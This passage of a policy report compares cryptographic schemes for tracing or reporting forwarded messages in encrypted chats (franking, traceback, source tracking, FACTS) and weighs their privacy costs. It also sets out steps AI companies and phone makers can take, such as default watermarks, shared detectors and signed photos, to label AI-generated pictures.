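A rule for AI-marked pictures would affect far fewer people, but it would still apply to birthday cards and photographs with small AI edits. It would also give people who want to deceive another reason to choose a generator that adds no mark. If WhatsApp wanted to try it, the least harmful version would be a prompt that adds one extra tap on AI-marked pictures that people had already forwarded five times. WhatsApp could test this by showing the prompt to a random half of users and asking fact-checkers to compare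 false and harmless pictures in donated chats.

### Tracing a message to its first sender

The changes described so far give recipients information about a file. Cryptographers have also worked on how a platform can act on user reports when it cannot read the messages.

The simplest method, message franking, is already in use. When a client sends an encrypted message, it attaches a commitment, a short code that fixes the message's content without revealing it. The platform uses a secret key to add a tag to the code. If the recipient reports the message, her client sends the platform the text, the tag and the key that opens the commitment, and the platform can confirm that the message is genuine. Facebook introduced the first version, according to *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025). The platform learns the text and who sent it to the recipient, but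 not where that sender got it.

Franking single messages leaves out context, which matters when the lie is in a caption. Someone could report a picture and omit the earlier message that explained the joke. Namavari and Ristenpart extend franking to whole conversations. In a two-person chat, the platform counts the messages each person has sent and received. A report then shows the order of the messages and whether the reporter has left any out.

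Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart (2019), in *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, go further and let the platform follow a chain of forwards back to its start. In their scheme, F is a function that turns a key and a message into a random-looking code, and Enc(k, x) means *x* encrypted with key *k*:

1. Alice sends a picture, *m*, to Bob, and their clients share a random key, k₁. The platform stores the code F(k₁, m) and, beside it, Enc(k₁, k₀), where k₀ is a random key that leads nowhere.
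2. Bob forwards the picture to Charlie with a new key, k₂. The platform stores F(k₂, m) and Enc(k₂, k₁).
3. Charlie reports the picture by sending the platform *m* and k₂.
4. The platform computes F(k₂, m), finds the matching entry, and decrypts it to get k₁.
5. It computes F(k₁, m), finds Alice's entry and decrypts k₀. No entry matches F(k₀, m), so Alice was the first sender.

Until someone makes a report, the platform has no keys and the entries look random. A second version of the scheme also follows the links forward, so one report reveals everyone who received the picture through the forwarding tree. The platform could then send all of them a correction, which none of the other schemes allows, but it would also have a list of everyone in the tree.

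*Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging* (Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh, 2021) describes a method that reveals only the first sender. The sender's identity travels with the message in a form that only the platform can read, and only after a report. In the paper's example, a journalist reports a false story, and the method does not expose the person who forwarded it to the journalist, as traceback would. In the faster of the method's two versions, someone who receives the same text twice can tell whether both copies have the same origin. The slower version hides this and still takes only milliseconds.

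One report is enough to trigger any of these methods. *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (Liu, Roche and colleagues, 2021) presents FACTS, a system that acts only after many people have complained about the same message. The server holds a large table of zeros and ones, and each message corresponds to a random set of positions in it. When a user complains about a message, their app changes one of the zeros in its set to a one. The server sees the change but cannot tell which message it concerns, because the positions for millions of messages are mixed together. Once enough of a message's positions contain ones, the app of the next person to complain sends the server the message and the identity of its first sender.

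| Method | What the platform learns | Reports needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message franking | The message and who sent it to the reporter | One | A small tag on each message |
| Traceback, path only | The message and everyone in the chain back to the first sender | One | 36 bytes stored per message, or 3.6 terabytes a day at WhatsApp's scale |
| Traceback, whole tree | The message and everyone in its forwarding tree | One | Under 100 bytes stored per message |
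| Source tracking | The message and its first sender | One | No stored data, but about 600 extra bytes sent per message in the faster version |
| FACTS | The message and its first sender | Hundreds or more | A 12-megabyte table and a delay of about 0.1 seconds per message |

FACTS also lets the server's operator see who complains and when. If Alice messages Bob and he complains a minute later, the operator can guess which message upset him. The operator must also be honest, since a dishonest one could name the wrong person as the first sender. Speed may be a problem too, because the server handles one complaint at a time. If each took 200 milliseconds, it could process only 432,000 a day worldwide. The designers suggest using separate servers for each region.

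### The case against tracing

*Outside Looking In* (2022), a report on moderation in encrypted services, considers franking compatible with end-to-end encryption, but not tracing. When a user reports a message using franking, she discloses a message she already had and identifies the person who sent it to her. Tracing can expose someone she has never spoken to, so a government agent who received a leaked document could report it to find out who leaked it.

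The complaint threshold in FACTS protects the source of a leak that only a few people receive, but not an activist whose video of a police beating goes viral, because hundreds of government supporters could complain about it. Human reviewers could refuse to punish her, but the platform would already have her name, and a court could demand it. The threshold works best for private messages, but the people most at risk from tracing may be those who want their evidence to spread.

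Tracing would also miss many of the people it is meant to catch. In *thinking about traceability* (2021), the cryptographer Matthew Green is extremely skeptical that it would catch any criminal who takes steps to cover their tracks. Peale and colleagues acknowledge that if someone retypes a message, their method identifies that person as the source. Re-uploading a picture has the same effect, and in FACTS each upload would have its own complaint count. If 1,000 complaints were spread evenly across 100 copies of a picture, each copy would get only ten.

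Most traceback systems don't work on services that hide who is messaging whom, but *Anonymous Traceback for End-to-End Encryption* (Kenney, Tang and Wu, 2022) describes one that does. If a law forced a service to identify senders, as India's rule would, source tracking or FACTS would do less damage than a permanent log of who forwarded what. That doesn't justify adopting either one voluntarily, and labeling pictures doesn't require any of these systems.

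### What AI companies can do

An AI company can mark a picture before it reaches any app, so the mark doesn't depend on WhatsApp's cooperation. The most valuable step is to mark everything by default, in every product and for every customer, with both a manifest and a watermark. The manifest lets an app write an accurate note before compressing the file, and the watermark still works in screenshots.

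Companies could use some of the watermark's capacity to record how much of a picture AI made, which a SynthID mark doesn't show now. Apps could then label a retouched flood photo differently from an invented one. Two bits are enough for four categories, such as "fully generated" and "small edit". Repeating each bit 30 times would use 60 of SynthID's 136 bits. In the harshest combined tests, about 10.5% of bits came out wrong. At that rate, a majority vote among the 30 copies would fail less than once in a million times if the errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in practice, so the real failure rate would be higher, but a short code like this should still survive much better than an identification number.

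**Sharing a detector.** If every company used its own watermark, a phone would have to run a separate check for each, and the false alarms would add up. With *n* independent detectors that each have a false-positive rate of *F*, the chance of a false alarm on an unmarked picture is:

1 − (1 − F)^n

Five detectors, each with a 0.1% false positive rate, would together wrongly flag about 0.5% of unmarked pictures. In the earlier example where 1% of pictures had a mark, the share of correct alerts would fall from 91% to about 66%. OpenAI's and Apple's decisions to adopt SynthID therefore help messaging apps, because a shared watermark reduces the number of detectors they need, although a flaw in it would affect every company that uses it.

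AI companies could start adding visible marks, such as a logo or a line of text, today without waiting for app or phone makers. A mark in the corner is easy to crop out, while one across the middle spoils the picture for people with honest uses. Visible marks are most worthwhile on realistic pictures and videos of people or news events, because people sharing these could mislead others by accident.

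**Open-weight models** limit what these changes can achieve, because users can delete the code that adds the mark. Training the mark into the model would make it harder to remove, though someone with the weights could still remove it by retraining the model. Marking by default would still label the output of people who download a model and never change its settings. Websites that host models could refuse to distribute those that don't mark their output, as California will require from January, but people already have copies on their computers.

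Phone makers can do the most about old and miscaptioned photographs. If every phone signed its photos by default, as the Pixel 10 does, apps would have many more genuine records to pass on.

### The options compared

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above, and they assume that the recipient reads the label.

| Change | Honest forwarder | Careless sharer | Deceiver | Privacy cost | Who must act |
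|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest and note inside the encrypted message | Strong | Weak after a screenshot, unless the client finds a match on the phone | Weak, but he can't easily forge a trusted signature | Low if the app removes location and identity by default | Messaging apps |
| Phones sign every photo | Strong if apps keep the record | Weak after a screenshot | Moderate against old photos with new captions | Low with a new key for each photo | Phone makers |
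| Watermark reader on the phone | Strong for marked AI images | Strong for most screenshots, weaker after heavy edits | Weak | Low if results stay on the phone | Phone makers and watermark owners |
| AI tools mark everything by default | Strong if something reads the mark | Moderate to strong | Weak, because he can use an unmarked model | Low, unless the mark leads to a user's account | AI companies |
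| Visible mark on realistic AI images | Strong | Moderate, because people crop | Weak | None | AI companies |
| Extra tap before forwarding AI-marked pictures | Untested | Untested | Weak | Low, but it annoys harmless users | Messaging apps |
| Tighter limit on pictures with no record | Harmful for now | Harmful for now | Weak | High for people who remove records for safety | Nobody should adopt it yet |
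| Message franking | No label | No label | Moderate if recipients report him | Low, since the reporter chooses what to disclose | Messaging apps |
| Source tracking, traceback or FACTS | No label | May blame the wrong person after a re-upload | Moderate if he uses his own account, weak otherwise | High, especially for activists and leakers | Messaging apps, probably under legal pressure |
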